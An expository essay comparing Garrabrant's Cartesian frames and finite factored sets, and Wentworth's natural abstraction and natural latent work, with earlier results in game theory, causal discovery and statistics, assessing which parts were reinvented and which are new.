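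- *Externalizing* moves part of the agent's choice into the environment. If the two guards form a single agent, externalizing the second guard's choice leaves the first guard's frame.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an agent C₀ is a subagent of C₁ if and only if committing takes C₁ to some agent C₂ and externalizing then takes C₂ to C₀. The same relation therefore links a company to its sales department and a person before a promise to that person afterward. The tensor product instead builds a team from its members, but it can add spurious columns, like the one with the third person. Garrabrant defined variants in which some of these can be removed.

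Externalizing also lets the theory represent time. In a chess game between Alice and Bob, Alice's options are complete plans for the game. She can't observe Bob's first move in this frame, because her own first move can't depend on it. She can observe it once her first move is treated as part of the environment. Repeating this step gives a series of frames in which Alice controls less and observes more as the game goes on.

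Another addition concerns how much detail the worlds contain. In an example from the 2021 paper, someone may or may not ask for chocolate, and the environment settles whether the fruit on offer is an apple or an orange and whether there is any chocolate. This gives a frame with four columns. If the person enjoys either fruit at level 2 and chocolate at level 3, a coarser frame can record only enjoyment. Columns that differ only in the fruit become identical, and merging them leaves two:

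| | Only fruit | Fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| Do not ask | 2 | 2 |

Barr and Pratt had already studied Chu spaces with no duplicate rows or columns, so merging duplicates was not new. Changing K, the set from which entries are drawn, was a smaller part of the older theory. Pratt remarked that a set theorist would have no difficulty relating Chu spaces over different K, but he usually kept K fixed for technical reasons.

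What an agent can observe depends on the level of description. If the worlds in the umbrella example record only the weather, the uninformed agent's two rows become identical, and it counts as able to observe rain although it has learned nothing. So anyone using these definitions to find out what a real system knows must first justify the choice of worlds.

### Game forms and the logic of action

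Garrabrant knew that a Cartesian frame looks like a table from game theory with worlds in place of payoffs. In the slides for a talk, *Cartesian Frames* (2020), he listed game theory as one of the theory's three "conceptual parents", along with Hutter's model of agents and Pearl's work on causality. Game theorists already called such a table a *game form*. It gives each player a set of strategies and assigns an outcome to each combination of them, but leaves out the players' preferences. The philosopher Allan Gibbard used the term in 1973 in a study of voting. *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions* includes an example of a game form with two players, two strategies each and the outcomes s₁, s₂ and s₃. Any two-player game form satisfies the definition of a Cartesian frame, with one player as the agent and the other as the environment.

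"Ensure" has an equally exact precedent. An *effectivity function* lists the sets of outcomes that each group of players can guarantee. Vannucci (2024), in *Categories of Games and Chu Spaces*, gives the standard definition, which includes a set Y in a group's list if

some joint strategy of the group leads to an outcome in Y, whatever the other players do

For a group consisting only of the agent, this is Garrabrant's definition. Game theorists had also taken the idea further. In *On effectivity functions of game forms*, Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2009) credit Hervé Moulin (1983) and Bezalel Peleg (1998) with constructive proofs that an effectivity function comes from a game form if and only if it is monotone and superadditive. Monotone means that a group that can guarantee something can also guarantee anything weaker, and that adding members never reduces what the group can guarantee.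 Superadditive means that if two groups with no members in common can guarantee Y and Z separately, they can guarantee both together. Garrabrant's observation that an agent who can ensure a property can also ensure any weaker one is part of monotonicity.

The theory also had legal and political uses. Peleg and Peters (2010), in *Constitutions, effectivity functions, and game forms*, discuss Peter Gärdenfors's 1981 account of rights. In his account, a group has a right to a set of social states if the law entitles it to a final state in that set.

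Vannucci also describes a weaker kind of power, in which a group has a suitable reply to each thing the others might do, but may need a different reply each time. The uninformed agent has this weaker power over "I carry an umbrella exactly when it rains", because there is a right choice for each kind of weather. The informed agent can guarantee it. In general, an agent that sees the environment's choice before acting can guarantee anything it would have only the weaker power to bring about without that information. Game theorists had a way to measure how much this information helps an agent. They did not need Garrabrant's test for which events an agent can observe, because they usually specified the players' information at the start.

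Vannucci connected games with Chu spaces sixteen years before Garrabrant. *On Game Formats and Chu Spaces* (Vannucci 2004; journal version 2007) argued that nearly all standard game formats fit naturally into categories of Chu spaces. In the 2024 version, each row is a complete combination of the players' strategies, each column is an outcome, and each entry records whether that combination produces that outcome. The umbrella example becomes a four-by-four table with a single "yes" in each row. This table doesn't separate an agent from its environment, so its maps and dual mean something different from Garrabrant's. The 2024 version's 14 references don't include Cartesian frames either.

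Philosophers had approached the same subject through the logic of *seeing to it that*, or "stit", which Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced in 1988. Stit logic represents time as a tree of possible histories. At each moment, an agent's choices divide the histories still open into groups, and the agent sees to it that P if P is true throughout the group it chooses. A version that John Horty and Belnap studied in 1995 adds that P must be false in some history still open, so nobody can see to it that 2 + 2 = 4. Stit logic also assumes that any combination of different agents' simultaneous choices is possible, just as a Cartesian frame has an entry for every combination of row and column.

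An agent can see to something, in the stit sense, without having what Garrabrant calls "control" over it. The uninformed agent sees to it that it stays dry by carrying an umbrella, but it does not control whether it stays dry, because it cannot guarantee getting wet. The stit condition is closer to what people ordinarily mean by bringing something about.

The conditional options behind "observe" also have a precedent. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage assumed that any two acts can be combined into a new one that agrees with the first if a given event occurs and with the second otherwise. If each world specifies the state of nature as well as the outcome, Savage's agent can observe, in Garrabrant's sense, every event. Garrabrant turned Savage's assumption into a condition that an agent may meet for some events but not others.

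Neither Garrabrant's introduction nor the main text of the 2021 paper mentions game forms, effectivity functions or stit, though the paper discusses Savage's work on a different problem. The complaint about missing citations is therefore wrong for Chu spaces but partly right for game theory and the logic of action. The omission probably wasted little effort, because "ensure" takes one line to define and Garrabrant was mainly interested in subagents. It mattered more for philosophers reading the 2021 paper, which offered a new way to study groups as agents but didn't mention that effectivity functions already described what groups can guarantee. Cartesian frames are an old mathematical object with a new use, and some of the terms introduced with them repeat older definitions.

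### Later use

Garrabrant hoped that a sizeable group on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum would come to use Cartesian frames as readily as the standard picture of an agent exchanging signals with its environment. In February 2021, Stuart Armstrong related the frames to his own "generalised models". Andrew Critch linked to the introduction in a 2022 series on the boundaries of living systems and organizations, but defined those boundaries with Markov blankets, a tool from statistics. Many of the other posts that link to the introduction are later parts of Garrabrant's own series, announcements of talks, or reviews of the year's posts.

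The theory's limited scope may explain part of this. It describes what an agent could do, but not what it will or should do. Garrabrant and colleagues listed probabilities over environments as future work, and without them the theory can't express the claim that an agent maximizes expected utility. It also assumes that the agent can choose freely between the rows, so it doesn't help an agent that knows its own program compare $5 with $10, the first difficulty in *Embedded Agency*. It doesn't distinguish agents from other things either, since anyone can write down a frame in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight.

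Garrabrant soon turned to a related theory, finite factored sets, which divide a set of possibilities into any number of independent factors instead of into an agent and an environment. He was working on it by June 2021, the date of AXRP's interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*.

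## Finite factored sets and causal discovery

Garrabrant's theory of finite factored sets is partly a method for working out which facts come before others, so it has a direct academic rival in *causal discovery*, the study of how to infer causes from data without running experiments.

### Pearl's graphs

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. Suppose rain and a sprinkler can each wet a lawn and have no other connection. Arrows run from "rain" and "sprinkler" to "wet". You can't learn anything about the sprinkler just from knowing whether it rained, but if you also know the lawn is wet and it hasn't rained, you can conclude the sprinkler was on.

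A rule called *d-separation* determines which independences a graph implies. Two variables are d-separated, given what you know, if every path between them is blocked. In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), knowing B blocks the path. Where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), the path is blocked unless you know B or one of its effects. Pearl and his colleagues showed that d-separated variables are independent in every probability distribution that fits the graph, and that no other independence holds in all of them.

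Causal discovery applies the rule in reverse. A researcher finds the independences in the data and keeps only the graphs that imply exactly those. This assumes *faithfulness*, which means that every independence in the data comes from the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel out. If there are no hidden variables, the lawn data fit only one graph. Rain and the sprinkler are independent until you know whether the lawn is wet, so both arrows must point to "wet".

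The method can't determine how two correlated variables are causally related from those variables alone, because "X causes Y", "Y causes X" and "something else causes both" all predict a correlation and no independence.

In MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of a 2021 talk, Garrabrant called Pearl's theory the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein. He also called it "kind of cheating", because somebody has to choose the variables before the inference starts. Considering every variable definable from the data would avoid that choice, but many of those variables are functions of one another, and Pearl's method works badly with such variables.

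### Histories, orthogonality and time

Let S be a finite set of possibilities. A *variable* on S is a question with one answer for each possibility. A *factorization* of S is a set of questions, each with at least two answers, such that every combination of answers fits exactly one member of S. For the set {0, 1, 2, 3}, the questions "is it below 2?" and "is it even?" form a factorization. A *factored set* is S together with one of its factorizations, and the questions in the factorization are its *factors*. The members of S can be arranged as the cells of a grid with one axis for each factor.

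Three definitions follow:

- The *history* of a variable X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors whose answers determine X.
- X and Y are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common.
- X is *before* Y if h(X) lies inside h(Y) and is smaller than it.

Garrabrant's example was the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies at each step according to the state of its neighbours. If the factors are the starting states of the cells, the history of a cell is a three-by-three block of starting cells after one step and a five-by-five block after two. A cell's earlier state is therefore before its later state, and two cells are orthogonal if their blocks don't overlap.

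In finite factored sets, "before" doesn't always have its usual meaning. One reader imagined a row of sealed envelopes with numbers inside. Alice looks into three of them, and Bob looks into the same three and seven others. Alice's knowledge is "before" Bob's whether she tells him what she saw, he tells her, or they never speak. The reader thought the relation was closer to "depends on fewer basic facts" than to causation.

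Orthogonality also has a conditional version, which accounts for how new information can link factors. Two coin tosses have separate histories, but once you know that they matched, you can infer either toss from the other. Given a match, the history of each toss therefore contains both factors. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if, for every value of Z, their histories given that value share no factors.

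Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, proved what he calls the fundamental theorem. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if

P(x, z) × P(y, z) = P(x, y, z) × P(z)

for all values x, y and z, and for every distribution P that makes the factors independent of one another. The equation is the usual definition of conditional independence. The theorem thus does for factored sets what Pearl's result does for graphs, but it covers every variable that one can define on S.

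### A direction from two bits

Suppose X and Z are independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability 0.9, and Y is 1 when they differ. A researcher sees only X and Y:

| X | Y | Probability | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | No |
| 0 | 1 | 9% | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 81% | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 9% | No |

X and Y are correlated, since X is 0 in 10 per cent of all cases but in only about 1 per cent of those where Y is 0. Pearl's method can't find the direction of causation from these two variables alone. But the researcher can also consider whether X and Y differ, written X XOR Y. They differ in 90 per cent of cases both when X is 0 (9 out of 10) and when X is 1 (81 out of 90). X XOR Y is therefore independent of X, and it is the hidden bit Z.

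Garrabrant's proof that X is before Y has four steps:

1. X and Z are independent, so their histories have no factor in common.
2. Z varies, so its history contains at least one factor.
3. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in h(X) is in h(Y) or h(Z). None is in h(Z), so h(X) lies inside h(Y).
4. X and Y together determine Z, so every factor in h(Z) is in h(X) or h(Y). None is in h(X), so h(Y) contains something that h(X) lacks.

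The conclusion holds in every factored set that could have produced the data, including those with hidden factors. Garrabrant suggested that the method also identifies which concepts are basic. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue", which mixes green and blue according to a second property. If colour and the second property are independent, the same proof shows that colour comes before grueness.

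The first step, however, assumes that because X and Z are independent in the data, they have separate sources. One reader wrote a program that chooses Y first, making it 1 with probability 0.18. If Y is 1, the program tosses a fair coin for X. If Y is 0, it sets X to 0 with probability 1/82. This gives exactly the same table even though Y comes first, so no amount of data could distinguish the two processes.

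The defence is that the program produces this independence only if its probabilities are exactly right. If it makes X equal to 0 twice in 82 times, X and Y differ in 82 per cent of cases when X is 0 and in 90 per cent when X is 1, and the independence disappears. If X and Z really are separate bits, they stay independent whatever their probabilities. The assumption is thus a form of faithfulness applied to every definable variable, including XOR. Another reader doubted that this extension was justified, because the usual arguments for faithfulness don't cover variables constructed from others.

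That doubt is reasonable, because an ordinary graph with an arrow from X to Y also needs a coincidence to produce this table: Y must be 1 after X = 0 exactly as often as it is 0 after X = 1. The data favour a particular mechanism, in which Y is a copy of X that independent noise sometimes flips. The inference is weak in subjects where that mechanism is unlikely.

It also fails if both bits are evenly balanced. A third reader took X to be "taller than the median" and Y to be "older than the median". Because both bits are balanced, X is independent of X XOR Y however height and age are related, so the proof would imply that height comes before age. But Y is also independent of X XOR Y, which would imply that age comes before height. If height and age are correlated but neither determines the other, no factored set satisfies both conditions, and the method gives no answer.

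### The charge about causal representation learning

A commenter on Casper's 2023 post about duplicated research wrote that much of the Alignment Forum's knowledge of causality went no further than Pearl's textbook, and that factored sets seemed to be reinventing *causal representation learning*. Researchers in that field try to find the variables of a causal model in raw data, such as the positions of objects in the pixels of a photograph. The commenter linked to a 2021 survey by Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues, *Toward Causal Representation Learning*.

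A defender replied that the survey did not seem to go beyond the usual account of Pearl's theory, and asked where it covered factored sets. The critic then argued more narrowly that factored sets were a distinct approach to a question that hundreds of other researchers were working on, and that anyone who did not know that work was unlikely to improve on it. The defender thought factored sets were more an extension of Pearl's theory than a distinct approach, and wrote that Garrabrant knew Pearl's work and had deliberately built on it. The defender added that the survey discussed how to find the right variables but did not offer a solution. The defender did agree that people in alignment are insular and often reinvent what already exists.

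The survey supports the narrower charge. Schölkopf and colleagues make almost the same complaint as Garrabrant, that causal models usually start from variables already supplied, whereas real-world data arrives as raw observations such as pixels. They also propose a similar model, in which independent sources of noise feed into a few hidden causal variables that together generate the image. In a factored set, independent factors likewise determine all observations.

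The methods have little in common, though. Schölkopf and colleagues want to train neural networks to find the hidden variables, and they discuss results showing that this is impossible without further assumptions or information. They present the general problem as a research programme, so the defender was right that they don't solve it. Others have since solved special cases. In 2023 Chandler Squires and colleagues proved that when all the relationships are linear, data from one intervention on each hidden variable are enough to recover the model. Garrabrant's method uses no interventions and no neural networks, and nothing in the survey resembles the fundamental theorem. By the standard used for these cases, Garrabrant and Schölkopf and colleagues address the same question by different methods.

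### Earlier ways to find a direction

The critic could have made a stronger case with the two-bit example. Garrabrant presented X XOR Y as the obvious next question, one that Pearl's way of thinking had hidden. But researchers in causal discovery had been inferring directions from two variables for years, mostly with *additive noise models*:

Y = f(X) + N, where the noise N is independent of X

If such a model fits from X to Y but none fits from Y to X, the researcher infers that X causes Y. By 2009 several groups had shown that for continuous variables the model usually fits in only one direction. The main exception is a linear relationship in which everything follows a bell curve.

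*Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2009) extended the idea to variables with a limited number of values. In one version, addition wraps around, as it does for days of the week. With only two values, 1 + 1 = 0, so addition is the same as XOR. If f isn't constant, it must either copy X or flip it, so the noise is X XOR Y or its opposite. Two correlated bits therefore fit a model from X to Y exactly when X is independent of X XOR Y.

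This test is the same as Garrabrant's and predates it by twelve years. It gives the same answer for the example, because the model fits from X to Y but not from Y to X. It doesn't fit from Y to X because X and Y differ in about 99 per cent of cases when Y is 0 but in 50 per cent when Y is 1. Like Garrabrant's test, it fails when both bits are evenly balanced. The model then fits both ways, and the method reports the direction as undetermined.

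Others had studied the binary case in more detail. *Discovering causal structures in binary exclusive-or skew acyclic models* (Inazumi, Washio and colleagues, 2012) covers any number of bits, each a function of earlier bits with independent noise that sometimes flips the result. It shows how to recover the order of the bits if no noise source flips its bit exactly half the time. The procedure first looks for a bit that could come last. Whatever the values of the other bits, such a bit must be 1 with probability q or 1 − q, for a single number q. In the example, Y meets this condition because it is 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on X, while X fails it because its probabilities given Y are 0.99 and 0.5.

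*Causal inference via algebraic geometry* (Lee and Spekkens, 2015) classifies causal models of two observed bits by the equations their probabilities satisfy. When one bit is the XOR of the other bit and independent noise, the four probabilities must satisfy a particular equation. With the probabilities here, that equation is 1% × 81% = 9% × 9%, which is true.

For two bits, the strong charge holds, because the test and the conclusion had both already been published. The argument from histories is new, and it applies beyond this example. Suppose an additive noise model fits variables with any finite number of values. Y and N together determine f(X), and f(X) shares no factor with N, so the same steps show that f(X) is before Y. If f gives a different result for each value of X, then X is also before Y. Part of the older method thus follows from a general assumption about independence in factored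 sets, whereas Peters and colleagues adopt their rule as a separate principle.

The older work had the advantage of usable algorithms. Peters and colleagues tested their algorithm on 1,000 simulated models with whole-number variables. It found the right causal direction in 89.9 per cent of cases and gave no answer in the rest. On measurements of abalone, a kind of shellfish, it correctly inferred that sex affects size. On daily temperatures from a German town, it rejected both directions, although the time of year affects the temperature. In his talk, Garrabrant still listed efficient inference as future work, along with whether a computer could always carry out the inference at all.

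*Information-geometric causal inference*, which Dominik Janzing, Schölkopf and others introduced around 2010, can infer the direction of causation even without noise. Suppose X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Y = X². The values of Y bunch up near 0, where the curve is flat. If Y were the cause, it would be a coincidence that its values are most common where the function from Y to X is steepest. The method assumes that a cause's distribution has no such connection with the mechanism, and measures the connection by the average logarithm of the slope. Here that is log 2 − 1, or about −0.31, from X to Y, and +0.31 from Y to X. The negative value from X to Y indicates that X is the cause.

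Factored sets can't reach this conclusion. When X is not negative, X and X² determine each other, so they have the same history and neither is before the other. Garrabrant accepts this because in his theory a variable is only the information it carries. This is a real disagreement with causal modellers, who hold that two variables can carry the same information and still be cause and effect.

### Separoids and the intrinsic model

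Conditional orthogonality obeys a short list of rules. For example, if X is orthogonal to Y, then Y is orthogonal to X, and X is orthogonal to anything that Y determines. Garrabrant took the rules from work on graphs and restated them for partitions. The statistician Philip Dawid had already done much the same. In 1979 he set out rules for conditional independence in statistics, and in 2001 he gave the name *separoid* to any system that obeys them. His rules allow one variable to be a function of another, a case that d-separation handles poorly. They also leave out a further rule that d-separation obeys, which Garrabrant argued is undesirable.

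The variables on a factored set form a separoid, so the algebra already existed. But a separoid has no factors or histories. One can use Dawid's rules to derive what follows from a given list of independences, but not to determine where the independences come from or which variable is earlier.

Hans Witsenhausen, a control theorist at Bell Labs, came closer to factored sets' treatment of time. His 1971 *intrinsic model* describes several decision-makers without assuming that they act in any order. It starts with all combinations of a state of nature and one decision by each person, which is a product like the one behind a factored set. In the finite case, each person's knowledge is a partition of those combinations. An order exists if the decision-makers can be lined up so that nobody's information depends on a later decision. The order may vary with chance. For example, a coin toss could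 determine whether Alice sees Bob's move before choosing her own or Bob sees hers first.

Witsenhausen and Garrabrant both begin with a product and derive time from information. But Witsenhausen needed to know in advance what each person could observe, and he was not trying to infer anything from statistics. In August 2021, a month before Garrabrant's paper, Benjamin Heymann, Michel De Lara and Jean-Philippe Chancelier used the intrinsic model to restate, without graphs, Pearl's rules for predicting the effects of interventions. So two groups were replacing Pearl's graphs with products and partitions at about the same time.

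### The missing integer sequence

Garrabrant also claimed that factorization itself was original, saying it seemed a natural concept that nobody had really studied. A set of four elements has 4 factorizations, a set of six has 61, and a set of eight has 1,681. He told his audience that he was very surprised not to find these numbers in the *On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences*, where mathematicians check whether anyone has studied a sequence before.

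He was right about the sequence, which he added to the encyclopedia on 30 April 2021 as A338681. The numbers are easy to calculate. To factor a set of six elements, one can put them all on a single axis, which gives 1 factorization, or arrange them in a two-by-three grid. There are 720 ways to fill the grid, but reordering the 2 rows or the 3 columns doesn't change the factorization, so the grid gives 720 ÷ (2 × 6) = 60 factorizations, for a total of 61.

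The concept already existed in algebra, where researchers have long studied the ways of writing a structure as a product. Textbooks describe these with pairs of partitions called *factor congruences*. For a bare set, such a pair is a factorization with two factors, except in trivial cases. In 1996 the mathematician John Harding published a long study of how the product decompositions of a set, or of a more complicated structure, fit together. The missing sequence means only that nobody had submitted the count.

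### Factored space models

More recent work presents the theory to a more academic audience. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) restated it in the language of probability and gave a shorter proof of the main theorem. Its six authors include researchers at the University of Amsterdam and Goethe University Frankfurt. The paper renamed orthogonality *structural independence* and called the factors "background variables". It points out that Pearl's models also contain independent background variables that determine everything else. Unlike Pearl's models, a factored space has no arrows between variables.

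The paper shows where graphs fail. Take the energies of all the particles in a gas, their average, and the reading of a thermometer that measures the average with some error. Once you know the average, learning the separate energies doesn't help you predict the reading. If you know the energies instead, learning the average doesn't help either, because you can already calculate it. A graph that represented both of these independences would also make the reading independent of the energies and the average, which is false. So no graph has exactly the right independences. In a factored space, the factors are the particles' energies and the thermometer's error, and the histories give the right answer in both cases.

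Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to turn any causal graph into a factored space. If X and Y are bits and an arrow runs from X to Y, the space has three factors: the value of X, the value Y would take if X were 0, and the value Y would take if X were 1. Two variables in the graph are d-separated exactly when they are structurally independent in the space, so Pearl's theorem follows from the new one. In 1990, Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Pearl extended d-separation to allow some variables to be functions of others, but according to the paper, their extension doesn't cover cases like the gas. The new theorem is the best evidence against the strong charge.

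A stronger version of the theorem makes the idea of a coincidence precise. If two variables remain independent when the factors' probabilities vary freely within some small range, they are structurally independent. The first of two fair coins is independent of whether the coins differ, but this independence is a coincidence and not structural, because it disappears if the second coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time.

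Even the stronger theorem doesn't show that independences in real data are structural, because the data come from one distribution, not a range of them. Inferring a direction still requires assuming faithfulness.

The paper discusses far more prior work than the talk did. It covers causal abstraction, which relates detailed causal models to coarser ones, and cites the survey by Schölkopf and colleagues. It also credits Lee and Spekkens with a discovery method based on independence between functions of variables, and notes that their method covers only two binary variables. This description is fair, and the discussion partly answers the complaint about citation. But the 27 references include nothing by Dawid or Witsenhausen and none of the papers that introduced additive noise models, although the paper cites a 2017 textbook by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf for another purpose.

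*A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) followed in the same month and extended the theory beyond finite sets, an extension Garrabrant had listed as future work in 2021. Its bibliography lists the factored space paper as submitted to the *Journal of Causal Inference*, where Lee and Spekkens had published their classification.

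## Natural abstractions, sufficient statistics and causal abstraction

Factored space models also belong to a second research programme, on natural abstractions. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists them among the programme's outputs and estimates that it has one to ten full-time researchers. John Wentworth, who started the programme, wants to know which concepts different minds would arrive at independently.

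His *natural abstraction hypothesis* has two parts. The first is that humans, AI systems and most other learners in the same world settle on roughly the same summaries of it. The second is that these summaries consist of information found in many places at once. For example, you can work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, but you can't work out the exact velocity of one atom from a distant patch, and hardly anyone needs that velocity to predict what the gear will do. If the hypothesis is true, an AI system will probably have concepts that people recognize, which would make it easier to understand and direct.

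The general idea predates Wentworth's work. Philosophers have long argued about *natural kinds*, categories that follow the structure of nature and not just human convention. Machine learning researchers were also already testing whether separately trained neural networks learn the same features. Wentworth's theorems have more specific precedents, mostly in statistics and information theory.

Two quantities recur in them. The *entropy* H(X) is the average uncertainty about X in bits. A fair coin toss, for example, has an entropy of 1 bit. The *mutual information* I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X.

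### The telephone theorem and the information bottleneck

The telephone theorem is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is two fair bits, and each player repeats the first bit perfectly but flips the second 10 per cent of the time. The first listener has 1.53 bits of information about the message. By the twentieth listener, the second bit is right only 50.6 per cent of the time, so that listener knows the first bit and almost nothing about the second.

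Wentworth's theorem says that something similar happens in every chain X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → … in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it:

1. I(X₀;Xₜ) never increases as t grows.
2. It can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit.
3. Far along the chain, each step therefore loses almost nothing, and whatever information about X₀ is still there passes on almost perfectly.

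The first step is the *data processing inequality*, a standard result in information theory. To describe what survives, Wentworth uses the summary

fₜ(Xₜ) = P(X₀ | Xₜ)

which is the list of probabilities for the original message given what player t heard. Statisticians call this a *minimal sufficient statistic*. Ronald Fisher introduced sufficient statistics in the 1920s, and Erich Lehmann and Henry Scheffé worked out the theory of the smallest ones in 1950. The theorem is thus a short consequence of textbook results. Wentworth's addition was to apply it to a series of ever larger boundaries around an object, and to treat what gets through all of them as the object's natural summary.

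His overall aim is close to that of the *information bottleneck*, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999. Someone observes X and wants a short summary T that helps predict Y. They choose the probabilities p(t|x) that minimize

I(X;T) − β × I(T;Y)

The first term measures how much information the summary keeps, the second measures its predictive value, and β sets the weight on prediction. Let X be the two-bit message and Y what the first listener hears. A summary that keeps only the first bit scores 1 − β, and one that keeps both scores 2 − 1.53β, so keeping both gives the lower, better score when β is above about 1.9. As β grows without limit, the best summary approaches a minimal sufficient statistic.

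In the bottleneck method, a person has to choose both Y and β. Wentworth wants the world to determine them instead, so that Y is everything far away and the summary is whatever information reaches it. That goal is more ambitious, but anyone pursuing it could have started from the bottleneck literature, which already had algorithms for computing summaries.

### A theorem from the 1930s and a sampling method from the 1980s

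In the mid-1930s Bernard Koopman, Edwin Pitman and Georges Darmois each studied when a short summary can replace a large body of data. To estimate the average and spread of a million heights that follow a bell curve, it is enough to know the sum of the heights and the sum of their squares. Most distributions don't allow this. Under certain smoothness conditions, a summary of fixed size is sufficient for any number of independent measurements only if the distribution belongs to the *exponential family*:

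P(x | θ) = h(x) × exp(U(θ) · g(x)) / Z(θ)

Here θ stands for the unknown parameters, g(x) lists the quantities to add up, U(θ) gives their weights, h(x) does not depend on θ, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Wentworth's *generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem* drops the assumption that the measurements are independent and identically distributed. Each variable may depend directly on a few others, and a limited number of variables need not fit the form the theorem predicts. This goes beyond the 1930s theorem, which Wentworth credits in the name. He hoped to use his version to show that once you know an object's natural summary, the remaining details follow a simple distribution. He mentioned a proof in 2022, but it was wrong, and he later put the chance that the claim itself is false at 80 per cent.

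He also looked for a definition of redundant information that needs no chain. Suppose three people each write down two bits. The first bit is the same for all three, and the second is a private coin toss. We pick one person at random, erase their note, and refill it by sampling from its probability distribution given the other two notes. The new note always has the same shared bit, but its private bit is random. Wentworth defines the redundant information as the mutual information between the original notes and the notes after this step has been repeated endlessly, which is 1 bit here.

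Statisticians call this procedure *Gibbs sampling*, a name Stuart and Donald Geman gave it in 1984. They use it to draw samples from complicated distributions, so they want the samples to quickly stop depending on the starting point. A bit that never changes is a problem for them because the sampler then misses half the possibilities. Wentworth, who pointed out the connection himself, is interested in exactly the information about the starting point that the procedure preserves.

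The definition is fragile, however. If each person miscopies the shared bit 1 per cent of the time, the resampled notes always have a small chance of switching from one value to the other. With endless resampling they switch repeatedly, and the redundant information falls to zero. An imperfectly copied fact can persist indefinitely only if there are infinitely many notes.

### The 2023 critique

In March 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of this work, having discussed it with Wentworth beforehand. They agreed that the subject was important but doubted his statement that the core theory was "80% nailed down". They gave several reasons:

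- Information theory ignores how a mind encodes what it knows. Some functions scramble a number in a way that is easy to do and practically impossible to undo. The scrambled number contains all the original information, but a mind that had only the scrambled version couldn't use it.
- The definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, their positions share information. If a physicist describes the same pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, the shared information can disappear.
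- The theorems concern infinite limits, but useful concepts have a limited range. The speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away and to nobody in another galaxy.
- None of the theorems shows that the surviving summaries are small, which was one of the main claims.

One of their complaints about method, that Wentworth engaged little with existing work, bears more directly on reinvention. Their own survey of related fields included the information bottleneck, Gibbs sampling, representation learning and natural kinds. They argued that saying which parts of a theory are new helps readers from those fields follow it and lets the researcher use what the fields have already found.

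Chan, Lang and Jenner also considered the defence that one person can supply ideas and leave others to prove, test and explain them. They accepted that this can work, but only if others actually do so. Wentworth had posted sketches of the telephone theorem and the generalized 1930s theorem about eighteen months before they wrote out the first full proofs. He had also hoped that a mathematician would tidy up his work on redundant information, but nobody had. Chan, Lang and Jenner concluded that researchers should not count on others to formalize or test their ideas.

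Wentworth entirely accepted the points about encoding and infinite limits, said he had been working on both, and admitted that he had once claimed too much about small summaries. He defended his choice of variables by arguing that physical influences are local, which strongly favours some ways of dividing the world into variables. Jenner was not convinced, arguing that the centre of mass is also a perfectly reasonable variable.

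Wentworth replied to the complaint about formality that a proof in the wrong framework is wasted effort, and that academics add formal detail to make their work defensible more than to find the truth. This is a fair reason to postpone proofs, but not to neglect the literature, since a search for earlier work can show which framework is right. His point-by-point reply did not address the complaint about neglected literature.

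Nate Soares of MIRI published a shorter and harsher review soon afterwards. Soares had pursued the same idea independently and liked Wentworth's intuitions, but thought the technical results were oversold. One theorem about redundant information requires infinitely many variables, so it could not explain a concept like "window", because there are only finitely many windows. Soares also objected that the generalized 1930s theorem assumes a small summary exists, when the real puzzle is why such summaries are so common. Wentworth conceded this was a "great big gap" that he had overlooked.

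Soares was not accusing him of repeating known results. If anything, that accusation would conflict with the complaint Soares did make, because a well-known theorem would at least have come with a correct statement and a reliable proof.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell then developed a simpler framework. In *Natural Latents: The Math*, they wrote that the framework handled approximation well, which they called a major piece missing from the earlier work. The fullest account is *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025).

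A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latents. Alice wants a guarantee that she can work out the value of her latent from the value of Bob's, whatever latent Bob happens to use. Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions:

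- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

A *natural latent* meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is approximately one. You can determine it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, learning the details of one chunk gives you almost no information about a distant one.

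The main theorem is that if both agents' latents satisfy mediation, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. The proof in the exact case is short.

1. Suppose Alice's latent is natural, so she can compute it from X₁ or from X₂. Once the value of Bob's latent is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. Bob's latent therefore fixes Alice's.
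2. Now suppose Alice has the guarantee. Bob is free to use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ as well. It therefore satisfies redundancy.

The result also holds approximately. In one of the paper's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two answers usually match, and the uncertainty about the first answer given the second batch averages 0.058 bits. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias then has an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about Carol's answer.

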